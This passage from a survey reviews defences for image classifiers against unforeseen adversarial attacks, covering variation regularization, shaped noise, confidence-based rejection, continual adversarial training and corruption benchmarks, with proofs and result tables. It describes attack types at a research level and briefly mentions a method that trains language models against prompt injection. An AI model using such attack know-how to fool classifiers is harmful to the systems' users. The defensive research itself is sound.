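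*DASH* (2025) combines several norm-bounded attacks and adjusts their contributions to cause errors while keeping the visible change small. It works against adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and the paper reports a higher success rate and better image quality than earlier perceptual attacks.

*Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025) uses a generative model to produce new pictures of the same subject, rather than staying close to one image, and hides the adversarial change in a different pose, viewpoint or background. A person would still give the new picture the same label, but it can be far from the original by any measure of visual similarity. An LPIPS ball around a training image contains such pictures only by accident, and a ball large enough to contain them would also contain pictures of other subjects.

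*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) bases its "projected displacement" measure on the classification task instead of human vision. The measure depends on the image and the direction of the change, and uses the training data to estimate how far the change moves the image towards another class. A slight change towards another class can therefore count as larger than a big change that preserves the class. The paper suggests that others develop training methods for this measure.

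None of these four works trains a classifier against its new measure or attack as PAT does, so they do not show that the approach scales. Laidlaw and colleagues' largest networks are ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet-100, and self-bounded training took about five days on four GPUs. Full ImageNet has roughly ten times as many images, so training would take about 50 days on the same hardware. Newer GPUs would shorten that, and fine-tuning an already robust network might shorten it further, as it did for E-AT, which needed about 13.5 hours for its single epoch on full ImageNet. But Croce and Hein's test on eight unseen attacks uses only CIFAR-10, so E-AT's advantage over PAT might not hold on larger images.

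## Regularization aimed at attacks not seen in training

PAT tries to protect against unseen attacks by training on a better-chosen perturbation set. Another approach keeps the set fixed and adds a regularizer, an extra term in the training loss. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) derives such a term from a bound on how much an unseen attack can raise the loss.

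### A bound on the extra loss

Training uses a source set S of perturbations, and the attacker uses a target set T. For any perturbation set N, let L_N(f) be the highest loss that a perturbation in N can cause in the network f, averaged over images. If T lies inside S, L_T(f) cannot exceed L_S(f), and training already covers the attacker. Dai and colleagues call the attacker unforeseen when T contains all of S and more. An L2 ball doesn't contain an L∞ ball, so when they test an L∞-trained network on L2 attacks, they let the attacker use either L2 or L∞ perturbations.

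They split the network into a feature extractor h and a final classifier g that works on the features. If N(x) is the set of altered versions of image x, the variation of h over N is

V(h, N) = E[ max over x₁, x₂ in N(x) of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖₂ ].

This is the largest distance between the features of two altered copies of the same image, averaged over images. The bound is

L_T(f) − L_S(f) ≤ ρσ · V(h, T),

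where ρ limits how fast the loss can change with the output of g, and σ limits how fast that output can change with the features. The proof has four steps.

1. For each image, take the worst change in T and the worst change in S. The difference between their losses is at most the largest difference between the loss at any point of T and the loss at any point of S.
2. That difference is at most ρ times the distance between the network's outputs at the two points.
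3. The distance between the outputs is at most σ times the distance between the features.
4. S lies inside T, so both points are in T, and the distance between their features is at most the maximum that defines the variation.

The bound is loose. When S and T are the same set, the left side is zero but the right side usually isn't. An appendix gives a tighter version, which uses the feature distance from each point of T to the nearest point of S. Someone training a model without knowing T can't calculate either bound.

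### The expansion condition

Dai and colleagues bound the variation over T using the variation over S, which the trainer can calculate. They assume an increasing function s, called an expansion function, that approaches zero as its input does and satisfies V(h, T) ≤ s(V(h, S)) for every feature extractor h that training might produce. The extra loss is then at most ρσ · s(V(h, S)). Because s is increasing, reducing the variation over S reduces this bound, even if the trainer doesn't know s or T.

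Dai and colleagues prove that such a function exists between norm balls when h is linear and its matrix is well-conditioned. Stretching S by a factor of k multiplies the variation of a linear h by k, so the growth factor from the comparison of norms can serve as the slope of s. Their formula is much looser. When the L∞ radius doubles on CIFAR-10, the variation also doubles, but the formula gives a slope of at least 110.

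The condition fails when S contains only the unaltered image, because the variation over S is then zero for every network. It can also fail with a realistic S. For example, features built from the threshold filters that Tramèr and Boneh found on MNIST would hardly vary inside an L∞ ball of radius 0.3, but could vary a lot under an L2 attack that changes a few pixels by more than 0.3.

For ordinary neural networks the evidence is empirical. Dai and colleagues measured source and target variation on 315 snapshots of ResNet-18 networks for each source set, L∞ and L2, and found that a straight line with a fairly small slope lay above all the points. The same was true when the target was the flow attack StAdv. But the definition covers every network that training could produce, and 315 snapshots can't guarantee that the line lies above all of them. When StAdv was the source, the target variation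 rose much more steeply near zero, where a penalty on variation pushes networks.

They then used the fitted lines to predict the loss under unseen attacks. For an L∞-trained network with a source loss of 0.93, the predicted loss at twice the radius was 12.85 and the measured loss was 2.44. With variation regularization, the predicted loss was 3.64 and the measured loss was 1.76. All six predictions for L∞-trained networks were above 2.30, roughly the loss of a classifier that gives all ten classes equal probability, so the bound could not show that these networks did better than guessing. In two of the six cases for L2 training, the measured loss was higher than the prediction, which would be impossible if the bound were valid. PGD may have underestimated the variation in those cases, since it finds only a lower limit on the true maximum. The theory therefore motivates the method but is of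 little use for predicting how robust a particular network will be.

### Variation regularization

The training objective is the usual adversarial loss plus λ times the variation over S, where λ is the regularization strength.

1. Run PGD as usual to find the most damaging change in S.
2. Start two more copies of the image at random points in S.
3. Measure the distance between the network's output scores for the two copies, and move both copies one gradient step in the direction that increases it. Project each copy back into S.
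4. Repeat for ten steps, then add λ times the final distance to the loss from step 1.

The second search doesn't use the label. It looks for the two points in the set that the network treats most differently, whereas methods such as RAMP compare copies that an attack has already made. Because the search follows two copies at once, training can take three times as long as ordinary adversarial training.

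The table gives accuracy in per cent without and with the regularizer. Every attacker can also use the source attack. The source radii are 8/255 for L∞ and 0.5 for L2. The union also includes the colour attack ReColorAdv. ImageNette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Data, network and source | Clean | Source attack | L∞, 12/255 | L2, 1 | StAdv | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, L2 | 88.5 → 85.2 | 66.7 → 67.4 | 6.4 → 13.4 | 34.7 → 40.7 | 0.8 → 34.4 | 0.3 → 11.8 |
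| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, L∞ | 82.8 → 72.9 | 47.5 → 48.8 | 28.1 → 33.7 | 24.9 → 24.4 | 4.4 → 18.6 | 2.5 → 12.6 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10, L∞ | 85.9 → 72.7 | 49.9 → 49.9 | 28.7 → 35.1 | 20.9 → 22.3 | 2.3 → 25.3 | 1.1 → 14.7 |
| ImageNette, ResNet-18, L∞ | 80.6 → 78.0 | 49.6 → 50.8 | 32.4 → 35.6 | 49.6 → 50.8 | 34.3 → 42.4 | 25.7 → 31.8 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18, L∞ | 54.9 → 49.0 | 22.7 → 25.0 | 12.6 → 16.5 | 14.4 → 15.8 | 4.0 → 5.0 | 2.4 → 3.5 |

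Most of the gain comes from StAdv. The L∞-trained networks barely improve under L2 attacks, and ReColorAdv does not change union accuracy on CIFAR-10, because the L∞ attack had already broken every image on which ReColorAdv fooled these networks. Over three runs of the L∞-trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, mean union accuracy rose from 2.2% to 13.4%, with standard deviations below one percentage point.

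The loss of clean accuracy depends heavily on λ. For the WideResNet on CIFAR-10, λ = 0.5 gave 80.4% clean and 12.1% union accuracy. Raising λ to 0.7 increased union accuracy by 2.7 points and reduced clean accuracy by 7.7 points. The loss was also smaller when the regularizer was combined with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training. For an L∞-trained ResNet-18, this combination raised union accuracy from 3.6% to 11.8%, while clean accuracy fell only from 82.7% to 79.1%.

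Dai and colleagues also trained networks with MAX on all four target attacks. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained this way reached a union accuracy of 27.2%, compared with 11.3% for the better of the two regularized networks in the same test. On ImageNette the difference was smaller, 37.3% compared with 31.0%. When the likely attacks are known, it is therefore still better to train on them.

The norm-bounded results seem reliable. Dai and colleagues ran all four attacks in AutoAttack on the regularized CIFAR-10 ResNet-18s, and the gradient-free Square Attack broke no image that the other three had missed. However, they chose the epoch to evaluate by its robust accuracy on the test set, which probably raises all the scores slightly. The StAdv figures come from a gradient-based attack alone.

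### Adding it to PAT

Variation regularization also works with an LPIPS ball as the source set. Dai and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 with AlexNet-bounded PAT at two LPIPS limits. They used the same attacks and radii as Laidlaw and colleagues. Each cell gives the accuracy in per cent, first without the regularizer and then with it at λ = 0.1.

| Training limit | Clean | L∞ | L2 | StAdv | ReColorAdv | Union | Perceptual PGD | LPA |
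|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.6 → 85.1 | 38.8 → 31.4 | 44.3 → 37.1 | 5.8 → 44.9 | 60.8 → 80.5 | 2.1 → 24.9 | 16.2 → 48.7 | 2.2 → 29.7 |
| 1 | 71.6 → 72.5 | 28.7 → 29.4 | 33.3 → 35.1 | 64.5 → 61.8 | 67.5 → 70.7 | 27.8 → 28.8 | 26.6 → 56.9 | 9.8 → 30.8 |

The result at the smaller limit is more useful because PAT alone depends heavily on a well-chosen limit. With the regularizer, the network trained at a limit of 0.5 reaches a union accuracy of 24.9%, within three points of PAT at a limit of 1, and its clean accuracy is 13.5 points higher. Its union accuracy also exceeds the 21.4% of the MAX network in Laidlaw and colleagues' comparison. However, the effect appears abruptly, and union accuracy was only 3.7% at λ = 0.05.

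The rise under LPA from 2.2% to 29.7% may have occurred because PAT trains on a weak ten-step attack, which a network can learn to resist without becoming robust. Dai and colleagues saw this with ReColorAdv. A network trained on the ten-step version scored 86.6% against it but 39.1% against a 100-step version, while the regularized network scored 72.9% against the longer attack. Gradient masking could also raise the LPA score, and results from perceptual PGD and LPA can't rule it out because both attacks follow gradients.

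### Shaped noise

*Robustifying ℓ∞ Adversarial Training to the Union of Perturbation Models* proposes shaped noise augmented processing (SNAP), which adds random noise to L∞ adversarial training. The method relies on the paper's observation that adversarial training brings the directions of L∞, L2 and L1 perturbations closer together. A new first layer adds noise to every colour value during both training and inference, and the network predicts the class with the highest average score over several noisy copies of the input.

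Every ten epochs, the trainer runs an L2 attack on a fifth of the training images and measures how much the attack changes each colour value on average. Values that change more get more noise, while the total noise power stays fixed. At the setting for ordinary PGD training on CIFAR-10, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.23 per value, more than seven times the L∞ radius.

These are the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, in per cent, at radii of 0.031, 0.5 and 12.

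| Training | Clean | L∞ | L2 | L1 | Union | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 84.6 | 48.8 | 62.3 | 15.0 | 15.0 | 354 |
| PGD with SNAP | 83.0 | 44.8 | 68.6 | 40.1 | 35.6 | 403 |
| TRADES | 82.1 | 50.2 | 59.6 | 19.8 | 19.7 | 516 |
| TRADES with SNAP | 80.9 | 45.2 | 66.9 | 46.6 | 41.2 | 566 |

Most of SNAP's gain is under L1 attacks. Laplace noise, which produces more extreme values than Gaussian or uniform noise of the same power, worked best, probably because a few large changes resemble an L1 attack. Unshaped Laplace noise could also reach a union accuracy of about 38%, but with clean accuracy roughly four points lower, so adding noise seems to matter more than shaping it. On ImageNet, at radii of 2/255, 2 and 72, SNAP raised a ResNet-50's union accuracy from 12.6% to 32.4% and its clean accuracy from 61.7% to 66.8%.

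Random noise can make gradients useless to an attacker, so testing SNAP required adapted attacks. Patil and colleagues, who developed SNAP, let the attacker differentiate through the noise layer and average the scores of eight noisy copies before each gradient step. On the TRADES network with SNAP, two gradient-free L2 attacks did no better than a gradient-based one. They did not run a similar check for L1, where SNAP gains most, and their L1 attack may have been too weak. Their L∞-trained network scored 15.0% under that attack, while Croce and Hein's L∞-trained network scored 6.3% at the same L1 radius under a stronger one. SNAP's union accuracy is probably somewhat lower than the figure in the table.

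L1 and L2 attacks are not entirely unseen by SNAP, which uses L2 attacks to shape its noise and favours the Laplace distribution for its L1 accuracy. Against ReColorAdv, which played no part in the design, SNAP lowered accuracy from 53.5% to 51.3%. If only L1, L2 and L∞ attacks matter, E-AT fine-tuning achieves a union accuracy similar to SNAP's, 42.2%, under stronger attacks and without noise at test time.

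### Manifold regularization

Jin and Rinard's manifold regularization (2020) uses no attack in training. As Dai and colleagues describe it, the method draws a random perturbation p that moves every colour value up or down by the full radius, runs the network on x + p and x − p, and computes two penalties by comparing the results.

- One counts the units in the network that are active for one copy and inactive for the other.
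- The other is the squared distance between the two outputs.

In a network of ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative, the first penalty encourages linear behaviour. If the same units are active at both ends of a line segment, the network is exactly linear along it. The second penalty then makes that linear function nearly flat.

To first order, an output score with gradient g differs between the two copies by 2p·g. When the signs of p are random, the average square of this difference is 4ε² times the squared Euclidean length of g. The flatness penalty therefore shrinks the Euclidean length of g, which an L2 attacker exploits, even though p comes from a corner of an L∞ ball.

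Laidlaw and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10 fits this account. The manifold-regularized network had 36.8% accuracy under L∞ attacks and 43.4% under L2 attacks at radius 1. The L2-trained network's accuracies were close to these, at 39.5% and 47.8%, while the L∞-trained network's were far from them, at 49.0% and 19.2%. The manifold-regularized network also had 28.4% accuracy under StAdv, compared with 7.8% for the L2-trained network, and the calculation doesn't explain this difference. Its union accuracy of 21.2% is about the same as that of MAX, but its clean accuracy of 72.1% is almost 12 points lower.

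### Rejecting uncertain inputs

A classifier could also reject inputs it is unsure about. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (2019), by Stutz, Hein and Schiele, trains a network to give low-confidence predictions on L∞ adversarial examples and to extend that low confidence beyond them, then rejects any input whose confidence falls below a threshold. An unseen attack therefore fails if the network's confidence is below the threshold, even if the predicted class is wrong.

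Stutz and colleagues trained only on L∞ examples. They report better robustness than ordinary adversarial training against larger L∞ changes; L2, L1 and L0 changes (L0 limits the number of altered pixels); adversarial frames; corrupted images; and "distal" examples, which don't start from a real photograph. Clean accuracy also improved. They tested with seven attacks, some with access to gradients and some without, using up to 50 random restarts and 5,000 iterations. The attacks directly maximised the network's confidence in a wrong answer, which is the right goal for an attacker who must get past the confidence threshold.

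These results are hard to compare with the robust accuracies of networks that cannot reject an input. Suppose an attack alters 100 images. One network classifies all of them, 45 correctly. Another rejects 80 and classifies 12 correctly and 8 incorrectly. The first has the higher robust accuracy, 45% against 12%, but it makes 55 errors while the second makes 8. Among the images each network classifies, the error rates are 55% and 40%. Stutz and colleagues report the worst-case error over all their attacks, adapted to the rejection threshold, so a low figure can reflect frequent rejection as well as correct answers. Raising the threshold rejects more attacks but also more ordinary photographs.

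The value of a rejection depends on the application. Rejection does little harm in a service that sends doubtful images to a human reviewer, but a driving system that can't identify an object still has to act. An attacker who only wants to stop a system from working may even prefer rejections, and training for low confidence on L∞ examples makes rejections easy to cause. A fairer comparison would give an ordinary adversarially trained network the same option to reject, set both thresholds to reject the same share of clean images, and report correct answers, errors and rejections separately for each attack.

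## Updating a trained model when a new attack appears

The methods so far train a network once, before deployment, but a defender may later learn of an attack that defeats it. Retraining from scratch on the old and new attacks is slow, and the deployed network stays vulnerable in the meantime. Fine-tuning for a few epochs is much faster. The update should preserve clean accuracy and robustness to earlier attacks, but fine-tuning on the new attack alone often destroys much of that robustness, which researchers call forgetting.

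### Fine-tuning from one norm to another

Croce and Hein took networks trained against one norm and fine-tuned them against a different one, for three epochs on CIFAR-10 and one on ImageNet. The table gives percentage accuracies at the usual radii.

| Network | Clean | L∞ | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16, L∞-trained** | 90.7 | 65.6 | 66.9 | 8.1 |
| then fine-tuned on L2 | 92.8 | 47.4 | 80.0 | 34.0 |
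| then fine-tuned on L1 | 92.4 | 33.9 | 74.7 | 70.2 |
| **CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16, L2-trained** | 94.1 | 43.1 | 81.7 | 34.6 |
| then fine-tuned on L∞ | 92.3 | 58.5 | 73.5 | 11.4 |
| then fine-tuned on L1 | 92.8 | 29.2 | 75.7 | 68.9 |
| **ImageNet, XCiT-S, L∞-trained** | 72.8 | 41.7 | 45.3 | 2.7 |
| then fine-tuned on L1 | 65.8 | 25.2 | 47.1 | 33.9 |

Three epochs of training on L1 attacks raised the first network's L1 accuracy from 8.1% to 70.2%. This was almost ten points above the best published result at the time, though that result came from a much smaller network trained without extra images. L∞ accuracy fell from 65.6% to 33.9%. Clean accuracy rose, so a defender who checked only clean images and the new attack would miss the drop in L∞ accuracy.

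Much of this loss is avoidable, since the same network kept 54.3% under L∞ after three epochs of E-AT, though it gained less under L1. Fine-tuning can also remove robustness to attacks the network never trained on. The L2-trained network scored 34.6% under L1, and fine-tuning on L∞ cut this to 11.4%.

### Continual adaptive robustness

*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) studies longer sequences of attacks. Its definition of success, continual adaptive robustness, comes from an earlier position paper by some of the same researchers. The definition uses the network's loss on each image under the worst attack in K(t), the set of attacks the defender knows at time t. The defender sets a grace period Δt and two limits on this loss.

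- If the defender learned of any attack less than Δt ago, the loss must be at most δ_unknown.
- At all other times, the loss must be at most δ_known, which is smaller.

If the loss is the error rate, Δt is one day, and the limits are 85% and 65%, the network may fail on up to 85% of images for a day after an attack becomes known, but on no more than 65% after that. Retraining from scratch after every discovery can meet a low δ_known but needs a long grace period. A network trained for unseen attacks and never updated needs no grace period but a much higher δ_known.

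The definition measures time from when the defender discovers an attack, so it omits the period when only the attacker knows about it. The stricter limit also never applies if attacks arrive more often than once every Δt.

### Bounding the gap between two attacks

Dai and colleagues bound how much worse a network can do under one attack than under another. Let h(x) be the network's logits, the raw scores it gives to the classes, and let C₁ and C₂ be the two perturbation sets, with C₁ the more damaging. With probability at least 1 − ρ over a random sample of n images,

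L₁ − L₂ ≤ M₁ · (1/n) Σᵢ [ max over x′ in C₁(xᵢ) of ‖h(x′) − h(xᵢ)‖₂ + max over x′ in C₂(xᵢ) of ‖h(x′) − h(xᵢ)‖₂ ] + D,

where L₁ and L₂ are the average losses under the two attacks and M₁ limits how fast the loss can change with the logits. The proof has four steps.

1. For each image, take the difference between the worst loss in C₁ and the worst loss in C₂. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of these differences over n images is within D of its true mean, where D = M₂√(ln(2/ρ)/2n) and M₂ is the largest possible loss.
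2. The difference for one image is at most M₁ times the distance between the logits at the two worst points.
3. By the triangle inequality, that distance is at most the sum of the distances from each point to the logits of the clean image.
4. Each of these distances is at most the largest one in its perturbation set.

With a maximum loss of 1, 10,000 images and 95% confidence, D is about 0.014. It should be twice that, because the difference between two losses can range from −M₂ to M₂, but this hardly affects the argument. The conditions on the loss matter more. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, has no upper limit, so Dai and colleagues point to the error rate instead. But an image's error jumps from 0 to 1 at the decision boundary, so M₁ doesn't exist for it. A capped cross-entropy would meet both conditions.

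Unlike the bound behind variation regularization, this one doesn't require either perturbation set to contain the other. But it compares two attacks on a single network, whereas forgetting is a change between the versions of a network before and after an update. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't cover this change. A small gap also doesn't guarantee robustness, since a network that gives every image the same logits has a gap of zero.

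### The regularizer and the updates

The bound suggests penalising the distance between clean and attacked logits. Adversarial L2 regularization (ALR) finds the largest such distance in the perturbation set for each image, averages it over images, and adds λ times that average to the usual adversarial loss. The "L2" refers to the distance between logits, and the attack can be of any type. Variation regularization compares two attacked copies of an image, whereas ALR compares one attacked copy with the original. The ALR penalty is always at least half the variation penalty and never larger than it. To save time, the trainer searches for the largest distance with a single gradient step.

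Training has two stages, and the trainer can use the regularizer in both. Initial training runs for 100 epochs on the one attack known at the start. Each time a new attack appears, the trainer then fine-tunes the network for ten epochs in one of three ways:

- on the new attack alone;
- with MAX on all known attacks;
- on one known attack per batch, chosen with E-AT's error-based rule, extended to any list of attacks.

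### Four attacks in sequence

The main experiment used a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10. The attacks arrived in the order L2 (radius 0.5), StAdv, L∞ (8/255) and ReColorAdv. The table gives union accuracy (%) over the attacks known at each point and the total time for the three updates. For the rows with ALR, initial training also used ALR.

| Update method | After StAdv | After L∞ | After ReColorAdv | Hours |
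|---|---|---|---|---|
| New attack only | 41.1 | 8.0 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| New attack only, with ALR | 55.0 | 36.7 | 19.2 | 10.7 |
| Sampling by error | 48.1 | 29.0 | 29.4 | 7.0 |
| Sampling by error, with ALR | 55.8 | 35.7 | 34.9 | 9.7 |
| MAX | 51.3 | 35.2 | 36.0 | 18.1 |

A model updated on the new attack alone quickly loses robustness to earlier ones. Without the ALR regularizer, accuracy under StAdv was 54.5% just after the StAdv update, 11.2% after the next update and 3.9% after the last. With ALR, it fell from 61.5% to 47.3% and then 25.8%, so ALR slows forgetting but doesn't stop it. Continuing to train on the old attacks reduces forgetting more, and is always possible here because the defender still knows how to run them.

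Adding ALR to sampling by error raised its final union accuracy from 29.4% to 34.9%. MAX did slightly better without a regularizer but took almost twice as long.

The next table compares the sampling method with networks trained from scratch on all four attacks. "Hours" includes initial training.

| Training | Clean | Average | Union | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAX, from scratch | 84.3 | 54.2 | 37.4 | 61.1 |
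| AVG, from scratch | 87.8 | 54.5 | 30.4 | 51.6 |
| One random attack per batch, from scratch | 86.3 | 54.3 | 30.8 | 13.2 |
| Initial training and three updates, with ALR | 87.6 | 58.9 | 34.9 | 26.9 |

The updated network has the best average accuracy and is 2.5 points behind MAX on union accuracy. Total hours understate its advantage, because what matters once a new attack is discovered is how long the next network takes to train. The last update took 3.4 hours, compared with 13.2 for the quickest retraining. These times are approximate. The main text gives 17.2 hours for initial training with ALR, but the appendix gives 11.2 for a network with identical accuracies.

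### Other datasets and orders

Dai and colleagues repeated the experiment on CIFAR-100 and ImageNette, and with the attacks introduced in a second order (L∞, StAdv, ReColorAdv, then L2). These are the final union accuracies over all four attacks, in per cent.

| Data and first attack | Sampling | Sampling with ALR | MAX updates | MAX from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 29.4 | 34.9 | 36.0 | 37.4 |
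| CIFAR-10, L∞ | 37.2 | 38.2 | 41.5 | 37.4 |
| ImageNette, L2 | 36.3 | 42.6 | 41.4 | 55.3 |
| ImageNette, L∞ | 50.6 | 52.0 | 54.2 | 55.3 |
| CIFAR-100, L2 | 10.6 | 8.1 | 14.6 | 18.7 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ | 15.8 | 16.0 | 18.6 | 19.2 |

The effect of ALR ranges from a gain of 6.3 points to a loss of 2.5. Starting from L∞ instead of L2 helped every update method on every dataset, usually by more than ALR did. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, this is probably because L∞ is the hardest of the four attacks, and a long initial training against it leaves less for the later updates to do. Fine-tuning beat training from scratch only on CIFAR-10. On ImageNette, MAX from scratch was ahead by 12.7 points when the sequence began with L2, though it took 14.6 hours, compared with about half an hour for the last ALR update.

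### Regularizing initial training or updates

The experiments above change both stages at once, so Dai and colleagues also tested each stage separately on 12 attacks, including snow, striped noise and kaleidoscope patterns. They compared ALR with a penalty that takes less computation, the change in logits caused by adding random noise to the image.

In initial training, both kinds of penalty helped against unseen attacks. For an L∞-trained CIFAR-10 network, union accuracy over the 12 attacks was very low throughout, at 1.3% with no regularizer, 5.5% with ALR and 8.4% with uniform noise. The noise penalty reduced clean accuracy from 85.5% to 78.0% and accuracy under the L∞ attack from 51.0% to 40.6%, while ALR lowered clean accuracy by 2.4 points and did not reduce accuracy under L∞.

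Dai and colleagues fine-tuned ImageNette networks for 144 pairs of an initial and a new attack, sampling attacks by error. ALR raised union accuracy for most pairs, by as much as 8.7 points when the initial attack was StAdv and the new one used kaleidoscope patterns. It also generally raised accuracy under the new attack and lowered clean accuracy. Random noise penalties reduced union accuracy for many pairs. Dai and colleagues suggest that these penalties reduce robustness to the attacks used in training, which matters more during an update because the new attack is one of them.

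ALR had no consistent effect on accuracy under the initial attack, and that accuracy often fell when the new attack was L∞. ALR's gains in union accuracy therefore probably come more from improved robustness to the new attack than from retained robustness to the initial one. ALR lowered clean accuracy in some cases but not all. On CIFAR-10 with L2 as the initial attack, the network with ALR finished one point higher on clean images than the one without it, but on CIFAR-100 with L∞ as the initial attack, it finished almost five points lower.

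### What an attacker gains before the update

Until the defender updates the network, an attacker can use the new attack freely. In the main CIFAR-10 sequence, the initial L2-trained network classified only 2.1% of images correctly under StAdv. With ALR, it classified 48.2% correctly, so the regularizer is more valuable before the update than after it.

However, that protection depends heavily on λ. This network used λ = 1, and a similar network with λ = 0.5 scored 17.4% under StAdv. A defender who hasn't yet seen StAdv can't tune λ against it. The StAdv tests also used only 20 gradient steps, so a stronger search might find more errors.

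Ten epochs of fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 took about two to four hours when each batch used one attack, but the full response to a new attack takes longer because the defender must first notice the attack and write a version that can run during training. This is easy when researchers publish the attack and hard when an attacker keeps it private. In the private case, Dai and colleagues say that a monitoring system would have to detect and reproduce the attack.

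An update can also make the model more vulnerable to attacks not yet in training. L∞ was one such attack at the time of the StAdv update with sampling by error, and accuracy under it fell from 28.4% to 14.4% without ALR and from 34.0% to 15.4% with ALR.

### Other work on successive attacks

Several other methods treat each attack as a new task, as in continual learning, which trains one network on a series of tasks. Continual learning methods often replay old data during later training. *Defense without Forgetting* (2024) replaces the stored data with artificial substitutes. *Continual Adversarial Defense* (2023) adapts to each attack from a few examples with little memory, and reports that its performance levels off as attacks accumulate. Dai and colleagues point out that all of its attacks search the same L∞ ball in different ways, so this result doesn't show that the defence would work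 against a rotation or a colour change.

The method in *Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training* (Wang, Wang and Qian, 2025) has the same problem. They freeze a CLIP model and add small trainable modules as experts. Each new attack gets its own router, and a separate "sentinel" network chooses a router for each image. To train the sentinel without storing old images, they keep the mean and covariance of the features from each earlier attack and use these statistics to generate artificial features.

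On ImageNet, after a sequence of seven attacks, their network scored between 60.7% and 64.1% under each attack, compared with 54.8% to 57.7% for the best rival. Most of the seven attacks are search algorithms, such as PGD and its single-step predecessor FGSM, rather than new perturbation sets. All seven networks in the comparison also scored lower under FGSM than under PGD. If both attacks run against the network itself at the same radius, this is a symptom of gradient masking, and the PGD accuracies are probably too high. A convincing test would also let the attacker try to mislead the sentinel.

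Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Under Data Scarcity*, address the case where the defender has only a few examples of each new attack. They replay artificial features and add a loss that pushes clean images away from the decision boundary. They report higher clean and robust accuracy than earlier methods on ImageNet and CIFAR-100. *COPA* (2026) applies replay to language models. It trains a model on nine kinds of prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in the text a model reads), one after another, and most often replays the examples the model currently handles worst.

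## Does adversarial training help against ordinary image corruptions?

Common corruptions, such as fog, camera noise and file compression, also change images in ways that training may not have covered, but unlike adversarial perturbations, they aren't chosen to make a classifier fail. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the standard test for them, ImageNet-C, which has a smaller counterpart, CIFAR-10-C.

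Both apply 15 kinds of corruption to the ordinary test images: three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, snow, frost, fog, brightness, contrast, elastic warping, pixelation and JPEG compression. Each comes in five severities, which makes 75 corrupted versions of the test set. The usual score is the average accuracy over all 75, not the union accuracy.

Corruptions are also much larger than the usual attacks. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, measured the average L2 distance between clean and corrupted CIFAR-10 images. It ranged from 0.43 for the mildest defocus blur to 12.95 for the strongest brightness change. Only the mildest defocus blur fell within the usual L2 radius of 0.5. Norm-bounded training therefore covers almost none of these corruptions, and any benefit must come from robustness that extends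 well beyond the training radius.

### Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C at the usual radii

Croce and Hein also tested the networks from their eight-attack evaluation on CIFAR-10-C. All the networks share an architecture except PAT, which was trained with LPIPS. Accuracies are percentages, and the drop is in percentage points.

| Training | Clean | CIFAR-10-C | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4 | 71.6 | 22.8 |
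| L∞ | 81.9 | 72.6 | 9.3 |
| L2 | 87.8 | 79.2 | 8.6 |
| L1 | 83.5 | 75.0 | 8.5 |
| PAT | 82.6 | 76.9 | 5.7 |
| AVG | 82.0 | 73.6 | 8.4 |
| MAX | 80.1 | 71.3 | 8.8 |
| E-AT | 79.1 | 71.3 | 7.8 |

Adversarial training cuts the drop in accuracy from clean to corrupted images by more than half in every row, but mostly because clean accuracy is lower. L∞ training reduces the drop by 13.5 points while raising accuracy on corrupted images by only one point. A small drop doesn't by itself show robustness, since a classifier that always gave the same answer would have no drop.

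Compared with ordinary training, L2 training loses 6.6 points on clean images and gains 7.6 on corrupted ones, so it does better overall if more than about 46% of images are corrupted. The threshold is 69% for PAT and 93% for L∞ training. MAX and E-AT do worse than ordinary training at any level of corruption, because they score lower on clean images and slightly lower on corrupted ones.

Accuracy on random corruptions is a poor guide to which network will resist an attacker. E-AT had the highest average accuracy over the eight unseen attacks, which included optimised fog and snow, but tied for last place on CIFAR-10-C. The L2-trained network had the highest accuracy on CIFAR-10-C but averaged only 29.6% over the eight attacks, the lowest of any adversarially trained network in the comparison.

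### Why noise improves and fog gets worse

Results differ widely between corruptions, which the averages don't show. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, explain these differences by frequency. Fourier analysis represents an image as a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves vary slowly across the image and carry its broad areas of light and dark, while high-frequency waves carry fine detail. Most of a natural photograph's content is in the low frequencies. Random noise is spread evenly over all frequencies, many kinds of blur remove high ones, and fog and contrast changes mainly affect low ones.

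They hypothesized that adversarial training teaches a network to ignore fine detail and rely on low frequencies. If so, it should help against corruptions that damage fine detail and hurt against those that damage the broad pattern. They compared an ordinary network, an adversarially trained one, and one that uses a low-pass filter to remove high frequencies from its input. The table gives accuracies in per cent, averaged over the five severities.

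| Images | Ordinary | Adversarially trained | Low-pass filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3 | 87.3 | 92.4 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 82.8 | 74.5 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 80.2 | 87.7 |
| Pixelation | 73.2 | 85.3 | 91.6 |
| Brightness | 94.9 | 87.1 | 90.0 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 77.0 | 69.2 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 72.6 | 81.9 |
| Average, 15 corruptions | 77.3 | 81.0 | 83.0 |

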